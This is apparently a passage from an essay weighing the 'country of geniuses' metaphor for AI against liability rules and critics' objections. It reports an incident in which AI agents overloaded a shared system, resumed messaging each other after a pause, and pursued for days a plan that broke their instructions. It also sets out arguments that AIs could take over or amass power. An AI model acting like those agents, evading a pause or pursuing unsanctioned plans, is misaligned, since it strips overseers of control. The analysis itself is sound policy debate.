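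OpenAI both trained the models and chose a benchmark with many impossible tasks. On 4 July, agents' heavy use of the shared software system caused an outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, switched to a fresh copy of the system, and approved a restart on 7 July. By the next evening, agents were leaving each other messages again. An inquiry into negligence could start with OpenAI's decisions, though they do not prove it.

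The Decoder reports that METR proposed a broader investigation, which would have examined whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would address the causes. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded both questions, as well as whether the company's safeguards had worked. The published account is therefore very detailed about what the agents did, but much less so about what OpenAI should have done differently.

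For cases like this, List suggests strict liability, under which owners pay for any harm their systems do, even if nobody can show the owners were at fault. The food industry has similar rules. Owners would have a reason to make their systems safer and to buy insurance. Strict liability treats the instances as a workforce or a tool, which seems right for now. By List's conditions, OpenAI is also a much clearer group agent than the message board. It has managers who can make decisions on its behalf and money to pay for damage.

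### Objections to the metaphor

Some critics think "geniuses" is as misleading as "country". In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi build on work with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that large models are cultural and social technologies, like libraries, languages, markets and bureaucracies, and that seeing them as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. Markets and bureaucracies help people handle a complicated world by simplifying it. A language model summarises an enormous body of text, much as a price summarises a great deal about how people produce something. On this view, a person who consults the model is really dealing with the people who wrote that text.

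Farrell and Shalizi also point out that people have long treated nations, markets and bureaucracies as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi think none of these has intentions, but List thinks states can be agents. If Farrell and Shalizi are right, calling AI models a "country of geniuses" mistakes both the models and the country for intelligent agents.

The July incident is awkward for their view because, for days, agents pursued a plan that no person had given them and that violated their instructions. Farrell and Shalizi could reply that the agents were reproducing patterns from human writing, including the owners and vetoes. That may well be true, but Hugging Face had to defend itself either way. Farrell and Shalizi's approach is more useful for thinking about power among people. New bureaucracies and markets have always helped some groups at the expense of others, and an adviser focused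 on what the geniuses wanted could easily miss this.

Other critics worry about encouraging a race between states. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because of a belief that the first country to achieve AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The image of one side suddenly acquiring an extra country full of geniuses can only strengthen that belief.

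*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) agrees that democracies have to keep pace with China but says that Amodei's September essay contradicts itself. According to Bauschard, Amodei fears that AI could escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that it will remain an obedient instrument of states. This is not quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would also risk losing control, and that they could dominate democracies militarily "even if they avoid those risks".

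Bauschard is more persuasive about what national power consists of. Besides good software, drones need minerals, factories and engineers. Unlike a literal country, a datacenter has to get these from the country around it. He also cites a 2025 report warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it was too late. A Chinese adviser who took Amodei's thought experiment literally might recommend much the same.

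The word "country" also draws attention away from the company that owns the machines. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God* argues that Amodei acts as if he has special knowledge of how to regulate Anthropic, but wants to write his own rules like any chief executive. Tech Policy Press accuses big technology companies of shaping the language of national sovereignty around products they sell, and quotes the head of Nvidia saying that every country needs "sovereign AI". These criticisms are broader than the phrase itself, but when a company calls its future product a country, questions about ownership start to sound like questions about diplomacy. Amodei's own worries about who might seize power do include a "rogue corporate actor".

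In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the opposite complaint, that Amodei understates the danger. He thinks the country of geniuses could obviously take over if it wanted to, and would probably end up in control even if it didn't try, because just taking part in the economy would give it a growing share of the world's resources. He therefore worries less about a few people becoming very rich than about AIs accumulating wealth and power. He also says that Amodei's picture "buries the lede" by leaving out how quickly the geniuses would improve themselves.

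His economic argument depends even more than Amodei's on the national reading. AIs can accumulate wealth only if they can own it or control the people who do, and today's instances own nothing. Their owners might gradually hand over control, but that would be a further step. Mowshowitz also expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be "essentially perfectly coordinated", partly because many would be copies of one model. The agents in July were far less coordinated than that, although he is writing about much more capable systems.

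### What the picture is good for

Amodei says he wrote the January essay to "jolt people awake", because many American policymakers seemed to think there was nothing to worry about. The thought experiment suits that purpose. A national security adviser may not know what an instance is, but knows to ask about a new power what its goals are, what it can do, who controls it and who might misuse it. Those questions are also worth asking about a datacenter. And 50 million people, roughly the population of South Korea, gives a much better sense of scale than a phrase like "highly capable AI".

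The word "country" is less good at conveying how strange the instances would be. Unlike people, thousands of instances can start within hours, share the same flaw and all stop when someone ends their runs. Amodei's caveat about alien motives helps, but people will probably remember the word "country" better than the caveat. Fortune, for example, wrote about what "a hostile AI country" could do.

He could have kept the same scale without the diplomatic framing by asking the adviser to imagine a company that had acquired 50 million such workers overnight, all with the same training. The adviser would surely still be alarmed, but would first ask who at the company gives the orders, how soon anyone would notice if the workers stopped obeying, and who would be liable if they attacked somebody.
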